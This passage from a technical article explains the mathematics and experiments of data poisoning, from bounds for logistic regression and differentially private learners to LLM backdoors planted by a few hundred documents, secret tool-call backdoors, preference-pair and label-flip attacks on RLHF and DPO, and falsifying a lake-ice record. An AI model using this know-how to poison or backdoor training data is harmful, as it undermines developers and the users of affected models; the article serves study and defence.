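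Weakening a model takes much less poisoning than reversing it. If the target is a weight of +1, the clean points push the weight too far in the right direction, and G·θ⋆ is −25.9. A poison point that the target model misclassifies contributes a negative amount of unlimited size. One point at x = 25.9 labelled −1 therefore lowers the weight from 3.36 to 1. If inputs are limited to 1, the attacker needs 36 points.

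Ridge regression again has no such threshold. If the 100 clean points have the numerical label 1, a single added point at x = 1 with the label −202 forces the weight to −1, and with more clean data the attacker would only need a more extreme label. If a filter rejects labels outside the range from −1 to 1, the ceiling of ¼ per point applies again, and the attacker needs 804 points.

### How much damage a near miss does

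An attacker may accept a weight of −0.9 instead of −1. Lu and colleagues tested their threshold with an attack that adjusts the poison points step by step until their gradients nearly cancel the clean gradient. On a toy data set with two features, they chose target models that get every prediction wrong. The attack reduced accuracy from 100% to zero only when the share of poison reached the predicted threshold.

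Their results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, look different. The clean logistic model was right 92.35% of the time, and the target model, made by altering the clean model's parameters directly, was 70.87 percentage points worse. The threshold came to 115 poison points for every 100 clean ones. With only 10 per 100, the attack already lowered accuracy by 63.83 points, and with 3 per 100 by 22.97. (They computed the threshold with the two-class formula, which predicted the results better. The minimum they prove for ten classes is about a quarter as large, which is still well above 10 per 100.)

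An attacker could thus do most of the damage with less than a tenth of the poisoned points that the threshold requires. The minimum number needed to reach one exact model is a poor guide to the number needed to do serious harm, since many other models are nearly as bad and take far fewer points to reach. But some of the damage depended on unnatural inputs. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned images to the range of the clean ones, the loss of accuracy at 10 poisoned images per 100 clean ones shrank from 63.83 percentage points to 26.77.

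### A lower bound from rival models

The 0.2785 rule comes from the shape of the logistic loss. Suya and colleagues prove a bound that applies to other losses too and takes limits on the inputs into account. It compares the target with any rival model θ. If the learner returns θ⋆, then θ⋆ must do at least as well as θ on the clean and poisoned data together. Wherever θ does better on the clean data, the poison points have to make up the difference, and each of them can only make up so much. With F for the clean objective and a fixed λ, this gives

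number of poison points ≥ [F(θ⋆) − F(θ)] / max [ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ⋆)]

where the maximum is over all examples the attacker is allowed to add. (Suya and colleagues' learner averages the loss over the training set, which adds regularizer terms to both parts of the fraction.) Every rival gives a valid bound, and the best bound is the largest.

In the example with inputs no larger than 1, the rival θ = 0 has a clean objective 62.5 lower than the target's. One poison point can reduce this gap by at most 0.380, so the attacker needs at least 165 points. Rivals closer to the target give higher bounds, which in the limit reach the 276 given by the cancelling condition. For a support vector machine on the same data, θ = 0 gives the exact minimum. The gap is 100.5 and each poison point can reduce it by at most 1, so the attacker needs at least 101 points, and 101 points at x = 1 labelled −1 are enough.

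The numerator is also why the choice of target matters so much. A target that fits the clean data nearly as well as the clean model does takes little effort to reach, so an attacker with a broad aim should look for the model that achieves it while fitting the clean data best.

Suya and colleagues computed the bound for the models produced by their attack on support vector machines. The attack came closest to the bound on Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. A model trained on 15,682 clean records correctly classified everyone in three chosen groups as low earners, and the attacker wanted the poisoned model to classify them as high earners. For one group, the attack used 1,866 poison points, and no attack could have reached the same model with fewer than 1,667. For each of the other two groups, the bound was about 87% of the number used.

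The gap was wider when the attack aimed to lower overall accuracy. On images of the digits 1 and 7, it used 1,737 points for the mildest target, against a lower bound of 874, and 6,192 for the most damaging one, against 4,904. On 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, it used 32, 89 and 169 points for three targets, each about twice the bound. These gaps don't show whether the attack used more points than it needed or the bound was too low, because Suya and colleagues computed the bound from only the rival models that the attack produced along the way.

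They give no bounds for logistic regression. Computing one requires searching for the largest loss difference that any single example can produce. For the logistic loss, that search can stop at a local maximum, but the 0.2785 rule doesn't require the search.

### Learners that add noise

A defender can also raise the price by making the learner less sensitive to any one example. Differential privacy, a standard developed to protect the people whose records are in a data set, does this with random noise. A randomized learner is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one item and any set S of models,

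P(learner returns a model in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(learner returns a model in S, given D′)

A small ε means that one item hardly changes the odds of any outcome. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a limit on poisoning. Let J be the attacker's expected cost, for example the average squared distance between the learned model and the target. If the attacker changes, adds or deletes k items, then

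J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(clean data)

The proof works by changing one item at a time. Each change can reduce the probability of any set of models by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can reduce the expected cost by at most the same factor. To divide the expected cost by r, the attacker therefore has to change at least (ln r)/ε items, rounded up. With ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least 7 changes and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24. With ε = 1, cutting it to a tenth takes at least 3.

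For a given ε, these numbers are the same for a thousand records as for a million. The guarantee holds for every private learner and every data set, so it doesn't account for how strongly a particular clean data set resists an attack. A common weaker form of differential privacy allows the inequality to fail by a small amount δ, and its bound no longer rules out an attacker reducing the cost to zero with a finite number of changes.

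Ma and colleagues then attacked private learners to test how well they were protected in practice. They limited all inputs to a length of at most 1. In a test with 317 artificial points and ε = 0.1, the attacker wanted a logistic model to learn the weights (2.6, 0). Altering 10 points left the expected cost at 3.43, which Ma and colleagues did not consider a significant reduction, though the formula would have allowed a cut of 63%. Altering all 317 points reduced the expected cost to 1.20.

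One attack on the records of 310 orthopaedic patients was meant to get ten similar patients with abnormal spines classified as normal. With up to 100 altered records, it pushed the average loss on the false labels below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both classes equal probability. In a wine-rating task with ε = 1, altering 100 of 1,598 records substantially raised the predicted rating of a poor wine.

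None of these attacks reached the bound. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be loose, since it uses nothing about the learner except its privacy, or that better attacks may exist. When they weakened the privacy from ε = 0.1 to 0.5, the attack came closer to the bound. Suya and colleagues note that the noise added for privacy also makes the defender's model less useful.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomness can be essential to a learner when the attacker aims at a single test case. Suppose the training data are n tosses of a fair coin, and the learner has to predict one further toss that the attacker has already seen. The sample is usually within about √n tosses of an even split, so an attacker can make a learner that follows the majority wrong by changing about that many tosses, which is a tiny share of the data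 when n is large.

A randomized learner can change the probabilities of its outputs gradually, so a small change in the data has a small effect. If the attacker controls a share η of the examples and the class of models has VC dimension d, the best such learner limits the extra error to about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better. Because this limit depends on the share of examples the attacker controls, the attacker needs about ten times as many examples to cause the same extra error in a data set ten times as large.

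### Some predictions are easier to change than others

The minimum counts above depend on how firmly the clean data determine what the attacker wants to change. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this varies between images. Their attacker knows the clean data and the training method, and wants a neural network to assign one particular test image to a chosen wrong class. The attacker may alter 1% of the training images, but the changes must be too small for people to notice and the labels must stay the same.

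The test images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Across 100 images of planes, each paired with all nine wrong classes, the attack succeeded 78.94% of the time on average. It succeeded in every trial for 58.67% of the image–class pairs, but in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.44% of them.

Xu and colleagues found that training on clean data can show which images are vulnerable to attack. They trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly across all stages of training. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 plane images with the highest scores and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. The finished network's confidence did not help identify vulnerable images. In one comparison, it was above 99.8% both for images that resisted about half the attacks and for images that resisted a tenth.

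Part of the gap may come from images that hardly needed an attack. Across all ten classes, the clean model already gave the output the attacker wanted in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations. For pictures of dogs, the attack nearly always worked with a budget of 1%, whatever the score. With a budget of 0.1%, it succeeded on 66% of low-scoring images and 26% of high-scoring ones. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with only 500 images each, and some low-scoring images there were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues attribute this to networks that had not learned the classes well enough for the scores to be informative.

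They also used Lu and colleagues' threshold to estimate the minimum budget for each combination. The estimates averaged between 0.04% and 0.34% of the data and were usually lower for the easier wrong class than for the harder one.

### Triggers that the clean data never contain

Xu and colleagues leave out backdoor attacks, in which the attacker teaches the model to misbehave only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. How hard a backdoor is to plant depends mostly on the trigger, and the attacker can pick one that the clean data don't contain.

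In that case, a very small share of poison may be enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean ones. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

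The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned documents, rather than their share, also determined whether the attack worked when Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

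In the logistic example, by contrast, the attacker needed more than one poison point per clean point to reverse the predictions with bounded inputs. A likely reason for the difference is that clean data without the trigger contain nothing to hold the trigger's effect at zero, though this is an interpretation that Souly and colleagues do not establish. In the cancelling condition, an example pushes on a weight only in proportion to the matching feature. If that feature is zero in every clean example, only the regularizer acts on the weight directly.

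The logistic example can be extended to show this. Add a second feature, the trigger, which is 0 in all clean points. Each poison point is an ordinary input with the trigger added, (1, 1), and has the label −1. With λ = 1 as before, the formulas give the number of poison points needed to reverse the prediction for every input, and the number needed to reverse it only when the trigger is present:

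| Clean points | Reverse every prediction (inputs no larger than 1) | Reverse only with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 22 |

With 100 clean points and 6 poison points, the ordinary weight falls from 3.36 to 2.81 but stays positive, so the model still classifies inputs without the trigger as positive. The trigger's weight is just negative enough to outweigh the ordinary weight. More clean data raise the number of poison points needed, because they make the model more confident about ordinary inputs, which the trigger has to overcome. But this confidence grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

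A language model is very different from this example, and Souly and colleagues mention that larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples may also be a factor. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also trained models of the same size on half and on double the usual amount of clean text, and the same number of poisoned documents had a similar effect.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse the harder case in which clean inputs vary at random along the direction of the trigger. The attacker adds a trigger of adjustable strength to a small share of one class and changes the labels of those examples. If the share of poisoned examples is cut to a hundredth, the trigger must be ten times as strong for a linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong for a simple model that can learn a new feature. Both models lose negligible accuracy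 on clean inputs when the share is small. The result helps explain why neural networks are easy to backdoor, but it doesn't predict the constant count of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found, since their trigger stayed the same as its share of the data fell.

The figure of 250 does not hold for every attack. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a four-billion-parameter model secretly call a software tool. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

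Clean data can weaken a backdoor if the model trains on them after the poison. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Clean data mixed in with the poison can instead help the attacker, because the model learns from them to behave normally when the trigger is absent. In the *SilentCall* experiments, 31 of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean as poisoned examples showed the backdoor behavior on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

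## Poisoned preference data for language models

After a language model has learned to continue text, developers often train it further on people's judgements of its answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, producing a record called a preference pair. An attacker who can add such pairs can influence what the model learns to prefer. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many pairs it takes to give a model a chosen behaviour. Much of the analysis reduces to the logistic regression problem that Liu and Zhu had already solved.

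### From preference pairs to a policy

A policy gives the probability of each response to each prompt. Training on preference pairs starts from a reference policy μ, usually the model before this stage, and moves the policy away from μ.

The standard model of such judgements, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, assigns each response a reward r. The probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b is

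P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal rewards make the choice a coin toss, and a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two stages. The first stage fits a reward model. Nika and colleagues assume that the reward is linear, r = φ·ω, where φ lists features of the prompt and response and ω holds the weights. For each pair, let x be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The learner returns

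ω̂ = the ω that minimizes Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−xᵢ·ω)) + (λ/2)‖ω‖²

This is logistic regression without a bias term, in which the inputs are feature differences and every label is +1.

The second stage looks for the policy π that earns the most reward without straying too far from the reference:

π̂ = the π that maximizes the average of r(a) − β log(π(a)/μ(a)) over responses a drawn from π

The number β sets the penalty for deviating from the reference policy. If β is above zero, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is zero, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward.

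Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the two stages. The formula for the best policy also works in reverse, because a policy determines the rewards that would produce it, up to a constant for each prompt. The learner can therefore put β log(π/μ) in place of the reward and fit the policy to the pairs directly. Nika and colleagues consider log-linear policies, in which a response's probability is proportional to exp(ψ·θ), where ψ again lists features. With θμ for the parameters of the reference policy, the DPO learner returns

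θ̂ = the θ that minimizes Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−β xᵢ·(θ − θμ))) + (λ/2)‖θ − θμ‖²

where x now holds differences in ψ. This is logistic regression too, except that the regularizer pulls the parameters toward the reference policy instead of toward zero.

### How many pairs the attacker has to add

The attacker wants a target policy π⋆ and may add a set D of pairs to the clean pairs D₀:

minimize the number of pairs in D, subject to ‖π̂ − π⋆‖₁ ≤ ε, where the learner trains on D₀ and D together

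The distance sums the differences in response probabilities, averaged over prompts. To attack RLHF, the attacker can first find reward weights ω⋆ that lead to the target policy and then teach those weights. Liu and Zhu's construction teaches them with identical copies of one pair when there is no clean data. If there is clean data, the added pairs must also cancel the gradient of the clean objective at ω⋆.

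Nika and colleagues derive bounds for three learners. The table gives these bounds for models that produce one response per prompt, with c = 0.2785. It omits rounding, and its DPO entries are for an attacker who wants to hit the target exactly.

| Learner | No clean pairs | n clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, β = 0 | at most λNη² / (cσ²) | at most (2n + λ)(Nη²/σ² + ‖ω̄‖η√N/σ) / c |
| RLHF, β > 0 | at most λ‖ω⋆‖² / c | at most (λ‖ω⋆‖² + 2n‖ω⋆‖) / c |
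| DPO | λ‖θ⋆ − θμ‖² / c | at least λ‖θ⋆ − θμ‖² / c − n; at most (βn + λ)‖θ⋆ − θ̄‖(3‖θ⋆‖ + ‖θμ‖) / c |

Here ω̄ and θ̄ are the parameters that the learner would get from the clean pairs alone.

In the first row, the target policy gives one fixed response to each prompt. N is the number of prompt–response combinations, and η is the margin by which each target response's reward must exceed that of the alternatives. σ measures how well the features separate the target responses from the alternatives, so the bound is high when an alternative has nearly the same features as the target.

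A learner with β = 0 acts on any lead, however small, so the attacker can choose a tiny η. Without clean data, one pair is enough, just as one example was enough to teach a decision boundary. With clean data, the number of pairs given by the formula also falls to one as η shrinks, but that pair may need a very large feature difference to outweigh the clean data.

When β is above zero, the response probabilities depend on the size of the rewards as well as their order, and the attacker has to reach weights of a particular length. The term 2n‖ω⋆‖ covers the worst case, in which every clean pair opposes the target as strongly as possible. Nika and colleagues also give a bound for this setting that depends on β, on the divergence between the target and reference policies, and on how varied the clean pairs are. (As printed, the theorem grows in proportion to n, but its proof ends with n².)

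For DPO, the number of poisoned pairs needed depends on how far the target is from the reference policy. When there is no clean data, Nika and colleagues round this number up to an even number, because their construction gives half the pairs one label and half the other. That split is unnecessary, because swapping the order of the two responses turns one label into the other. In terms of θ − θμ, the problem is exactly the one Liu and Zhu solved. The true minimum is therefore λ‖θ⋆ − θμ‖²/c rounded up to a whole number, which can be one lower than Nika and colleagues' bound.

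### A case with two responses

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and a single feature that is 0 for A and 1 for B. The reference policy chooses each half the time, and the attacker wants the model to choose B 90% of the time. Those are odds of 9 to 1, so the attacker has to move a DPO learner's parameter by ln 9 ≈ 2.20. For an RLHF learner with β = 0.1, B's learned reward only has to exceed A's by 0.22, because the second stage divides the reward by β.

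The table shows how many pairs the attacker has to add if λ = 1 for both learners. Where there are clean pairs, A is preferred in all of them. The counts follow from the cancelling condition and are not in the paper.

| Learner | Feature difference in a pair | No clean pairs | 100 clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | any | 1 | 44 |
| RLHF | at most 1 | 1 | 126 |
| DPO | any | 18 | 62 |
| DPO | at most 1 | 50 | 174 |

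The general bounds are much looser. For RLHF with 100 clean pairs, the upper bound on the number of pairs the attacker needs is 158, and the actual minimum is 44. For DPO, the lower bound is −82, the upper bound is 1,618, and the actual minimum is 62.

The lower bound is negative because each clean pair could be one that the attacker would otherwise have had to add, so the bound falls by one per clean pair. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes the earlier paper as showing that the number of added pairs has to grow in proportion to the clean data. That is true only of the upper bounds. In the example, the minimum does grow proportionally, by about 0.44 pairs for each clean pair, but only because every clean pair opposes the target.

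### Is DPO harder to poison than RLHF?

Nika and colleagues compare the two methods by dividing their lower bound for DPO by their upper bound for RLHF. Poisoning DPO takes at least κ times as many pairs as poisoning RLHF, where κ is this ratio. They observe that κ grows with the distance between the target and reference policies, and conclude that the farther the target is from the reference, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the reference under attack, relative to RLHF.

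This reading treats the length of ω⋆ as fixed while the target policy moves away. But the paper's own appendix links the two. If both methods use the same features, the reward weights that produce the target policy are

ω⋆ = β(θ⋆ − θμ)

Without clean data, both counts then grow with the square of the distance to the target, and their ratio is 1/β² at any distance. In the example, this ratio is 100 before rounding up to whole pairs. With clean data, κ rises with the distance but levels off at 1/β².

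The same link explains why DPO appears more robust. Written in terms of β(θ − θμ), the DPO objective is the reward model's objective with λ/β² in place of λ. At β = 0.1, a DPO learner with λ = 1 is therefore equivalent to an RLHF learner with λ = 100, and attacking that RLHF learner would also take 18 pairs without clean data and 62 with it. DPO's advantage comes from a regularizer that is 100 times as strong in these units, not from skipping the reward model. A developer could get the same protection in RLHF by raising λ, but the model would then learn less from honest pairs.

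The bound is also informative only when the target is extreme. With 1,000 clean pairs and λ = 1, the lower bound for DPO is positive only if the target is more than 16.7 away from the reference, which in the example would mean preferring B with odds of nearly 18 million to one. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is uninformative when the target is close or the clean data set is large, but consider this acceptable because real attackers often want something very different from the reference policy. For λ of ordinary size, however, even a drastic change of behaviour can fall short of the required distance.

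### What the bounds assume

Nika and colleagues assume that the attacker can produce a pair with any desired feature difference. Given a prompt and a response, the attacker must then find a second response whose features differ from those of the first by a given vector. But the attacker writes text and can't directly control the features, which are internal to the model, and only some vectors correspond to any text.

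The bound on the features themselves also limits the attack. No feature vector is longer than 1, so two of them can't differ by more than 2, but the count of 44 in the example requires pairs that differ by about 5.6. For reward models, the theorems avoid this problem with an extra condition, which for one response per prompt requires ‖ω⋆‖ to be at least 0.64. In the example it is only 0.22. The restriction is more severe when β is small, because the target rewards shrink with β and each pair contributes less.

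The attacker also has to know the clean pairs, the reference policy, the features, λ and β. Without that knowledge, the attacker may need more pairs than the upper bounds.

Assuming a linear reward is realistic if the developer freezes a trained language model and fits only a new final layer. Usually, training changes the whole model, including the features. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, point out that several reward functions may then fit the poisoned pairs equally well. Which one the learner returns depends on where training starts and how it proceeds, so the attacker can no longer predict it from the optimality condition.

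Log-linear policies are a similar simplification. They fix the features of every complete response in advance, whereas a language model generates its response one token at a time. Nika and colleagues write that it is unclear whether their attacks are feasible for more general models, and their paper contains no experiments.

### When the attacker can only change labels

A malicious annotator can mark the worse response as better but usually can't rewrite either one. Nika and colleagues left this case to future work, and both Yang and colleagues and Kusaka and colleagues studied it.

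Yang and colleagues use the fact that, under the logistic loss, flipping a preference pair's label changes the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the current parameters. A pair with margin m and feature difference x contributes g(m)x to the negative gradient, where g(m) = 1/(1 + eᵐ). Flipping the label changes this contribution to −g(−m)x. Since g(m) + g(−m) = 1, the two contributions differ by exactly x, or βx for DPO. The attacker therefore needs a subset of the existing pairs whose fixed shifts add up to a given vector.

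In the two-response example, flipping 77 of the 100 labels brings the DPO learner to almost exactly 90%. Achieving this by adding pairs with the same feature difference would take 174 additions. A flip has more effect than an addition because it also removes a clean pair. The general lower bound of Yang and colleagues is 39 flips here, because it allows each pair to have a feature difference of 2.

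With many features, the right subset may not exist, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard. Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on the Stanford Human Preferences data set. In one test, they flipped 7 of 50 pairs, computed the resulting shift, and gave the methods only that shift. Both identified the 7 flipped pairs. The policy trained on the flipped labels was about 0.224 from the clean policy and 0.012 from the target. This shows that the search works when a small solution exists, but not how often one exists for a target that an attacker would choose. The test also used a log-linear policy rather than a full language model.

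Kusaka and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the number of label flips in attacks that already work. With fixed features, the labels affect the reward model only through a sum of feature differences, which has one component per feature. If there are many more pairs than features, many label patterns give the same sum and therefore the same reward model, so the attacker can search for the pattern with the fewest flips. If fractional flips are allowed, this search is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The attacker then rounds the result.

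The number of features matters here, unlike for a teacher who could write any example. More features put more conditions on the flips, so adding them can raise the minimum cost but not lower it. In tests on artificial data, savings appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

Kusaka and colleagues then trained three language models with DPO. They started from RLHFPoison, an attack by Wang and colleagues that flips labels so that the model writes longer answers. RLHFPoison flipped 5% of the labels, and the new method reduced the number of flips. The table shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

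| Data set | Model | Reduction in flips | Length increase, original attack | Length increase, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

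HH-RLHF has 160,800 pairs and PKU-SafeRLHF has 73,907, while the models have between 3,072 and 5,120 features. The savings were larger on the larger data set, as the theory predicts. The method saved nothing on a third data set, which had only 3,820 pairs.

For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the reduced attack cut the number of flips from about 8,000 to 5,600 but also halved the effect on length. In theory, it should produce the same reward model as the original attack. But DPO changed the whole model in these experiments, so the fixed-feature calculation was only an approximation, and rounding added further error. For the two Llama models on HH-RLHF, the original attack's results varied so much that the apparent drop in effect could be due to chance.

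### Learning a preference without acting on it

Other experiments measure how often a poisoned model does what the attacker wants. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained a Pythia model and a Qwen model with DPO on HH-RLHF pairs, 10% of them poisoned. Training raised the share of poisoned pairs in which the model preferred the attacker's response from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen. But on new prompts, the trained Pythia model gave the kind of response the attacker wanted only 30% of the time, and the Qwen model only 7%.

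One explanation the researchers offer is that DPO rewards a model for ranking one response above another, without directly making the preferred response likely. A language model has countless possible responses to a prompt, so it can rank the attacker's response above the rejected one and still give both a tiny probability. In the example above, where A and B are the only responses, preferring B and producing B are the same thing. For a real model, an attack may have little effect on what the model writes even if the learner has fitted the poisoned pairs, which the theory counts as a complete attack.

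Some reported attacks needed far less poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025) reports that Pathmanathan and colleagues planted harmful backdoors through DPO with as little as 0.5% poisoned data, and that Wu and colleagues manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the preference labels. These figures are hard to compare with the 10% experiment because the attacks had different aims.

PoisonBench, a set of tests for preference poisoning, covers a wide range of models. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that these tests showed a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned pairs and the effect on the model, with noticeable changes even at small shares. All of these results describe the poison as a percentage, so they do not show whether a fixed number of pairs would be enough in a much larger data set, as 250 documents were in the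 pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues.

Preference poisoning also requires a training method that uses outside preferences. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) contrasts RLHF with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and a fixed rule scores them, for example by checking a solution. GRPO uses no outside preference labels, so a malicious annotator has nothing to falsify. But this protection depends on who runs the training. Blagoev and colleagues poisoned GRPO in a decentralized system, where untrusted computers generated the answers the model learned from.

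## Hiding a warming trend in a lake-ice record

In most of the cases so far, effort has meant the number of examples. That measure doesn't suit Mei and Zhu's linear regression case, where the attacker can't add or remove data but can falsify numbers already in the record, by a little or by a lot. The learner is simple enough that a short formula gives the best attack, and two measures of effort lead to very different attacks.

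The data are yearly counts of the days ice covered Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, from 1900 to 2000. Mei and Zhu fitted a straight line to these 101 counts by ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression with λ = 0. The slope was about −0.1 days a year, or ten days of ice lost over the century. Their fictitious attacker wants to hide this warming trend by making the slope zero or positive, and can change the counts but not the years.

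### Two ways to flatten the line

Let uᵢ be the number of years from the midpoint of the record to year i, negative for the earlier years, and let S be the sum of all the uᵢ². The fitted slope is

b = Σ uᵢyᵢ / S

If the attacker adds δᵢ to the count for year i, the slope changes by Σ uᵢδᵢ / S. Since b is negative, the attack succeeds when

Σ uᵢδᵢ ≥ |b|S

Raising a late count helps, and so does lowering an early one. A day added or removed has more effect the farther the year is from the midpoint. (Mei and Zhu derive their formulas for a positive slope that the attacker wants to bring down to zero or below, so the signs here are the other way round.)

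Suppose first that effort is the sum of the squared changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ uᵢδᵢ can't exceed √S × √(Σ δᵢ²), so the effort must be at least b²S. The attacker achieves this minimum only by making every change proportional to uᵢ:

δᵢ = |b|uᵢ

The early counts go down, the late ones go up, and the record pivots around its midpoint.

Now suppose that effort is the sum of the absolute changes. Each day of change contributes at most u_max, the distance from the midpoint to an end year, so the total must be at least |b|S / u_max. The attacker achieves this by changing the last year alone:

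δ = |b|S / u_max for the last year, and 0 for all others

The same reasoning applies to regressions with several features. Each coefficient b is a weighted sum of the labels, Σ aᵢyᵢ, where the weights depend only on the features. To bring b to zero under squared effort, the attacker changes each label yᵢ by −b aᵢ / Σ aⱼ². Under absolute effort, the attacker changes only the label yₖ whose weight aₖ is largest in absolute value, by −b/aₖ.

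A five-year record, with times running from −2 to 2, shows the difference. Here S = 10 and the true counts in the table have a slope of −2, so the changes must satisfy Σ uᵢδᵢ ≥ 20.

| | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True counts | 106 | 98 | 105 | 92 | 99 | – | – |
| Best attack for squared effort | 102 | 96 | 105 | 94 | 103 | 12 | 40 |
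| Best attack for absolute effort | 106 | 98 | 105 | 92 | 109 | 10 | 100 |

Both attacks give a slope of exactly zero, and each is better than the other under its own measure. The pivot leaves the average at 100, while the single change raises it to 102.

This happens because the two measures count additional days differently. Under absolute effort, the tenth day added to a year takes as much effort as the first, so the attacker makes all the changes in the year where a day has the most effect. Under squared effort, each further day in the same year takes more effort than the one before, so the attacker soon does better by changing other years as well.

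This result also has a geometric explanation. Suppose the attacker may change only the last two years of the example. The attacks that just flatten the slope lie on the line δ₄ + 2δ₅ = 20. Attacks with equal squared effort form a circle around the origin, and a growing circle first touches the line at (4, 8), where both changes are above zero. Attacks with equal absolute effort form a diamond with its corners on the axes. A growing diamond first touches the line at a corner, (0, 10), and at any corner only one change is nonzero.

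With all five years available, the first and last are equally far from the midpoint, so the diamond touches along an edge and the solution is not unique. Lowering the first count by 10, raising the last by 10, and splitting the 10 between them all require the same total change.

Statisticians know this geometry from the lasso, a regression method that penalizes the absolute values of a model's parameters and so sets many of them to zero. Mei and Zhu point out that in the lake attack, the sparsity is instead in the changes to the data. The learner has no such penalty, and the attacker leaves many of the data values unchanged.

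### The price of a century of ice

For 101 yearly counts, S is 85,850 and the end years are 50 years from the midpoint. Under squared effort, the attacker lowers the first count by 0.1 × 50 = 5 days and raises the last by 5, with smaller changes in between. Under absolute effort, the attacker raises only the last count, by 0.1 × 85,850 / 50, or about 172 days. These figures treat the published slope of −0.1 as exact. In Mei and Zhu's plots, the squared-effort attack likewise pivots all the points, and the absolute-effort attack moves only the rightmost one.

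Lake Mendota has never stayed frozen for close to that long. The Wisconsin State Climatology Office's *History of Ice Freezing and Thawing on Lake Mendota* gives an average of 102 days of ice and a maximum of 161, in the winter of 1880–81. The falsified count would break that record even if the lake had not frozen at all in the last year. Lowering the first count instead is impossible because it was only about 110 days, so the falsified count would be negative.

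The attack is still optimal for the problem as stated. Mei and Zhu's attacker may add any number to any count, and changing one winter by 172 days is no worse, measured by absolute effort, than changing each of 101 winters by a day or two. An attacker who wants to be believed would need another measure of effort or a limit on the allowed changes. The table compares some options, computed with the same slope formula.

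| What the attacker minimizes | Years changed | Largest change, days | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared changes | 100 | 5 | 255 | 859 |
| Absolute changes | 1 | 172 | 172 | 29,481 |
| Absolute changes, at most 20 days per year | 9 | 20 | 178 | 3,522 |
| The largest change | 100 | 3.4 | 337 | 1,133 |

A realistic attacker might choose the third row. Capping each change at 20 days removes the absurd winter and adds only 6 days to the total, because the years next to the ends affect the slope nearly as much as the end years do.

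Changes of a few days would be hard to spot. The yearly counts in Knox's *History of Madison Lakes Ice Duration* (1995) have a standard deviation of about 14 days for the winters from 1900–01 to 1994–95, and the count fell from 120 to 65 between two consecutive winters in the 1960s. The measurement also involves some judgement. Traditionally, the lake counts as open if someone can row a boat straight from Picnic Point to Governor's Island without meeting ice attached to the shore.

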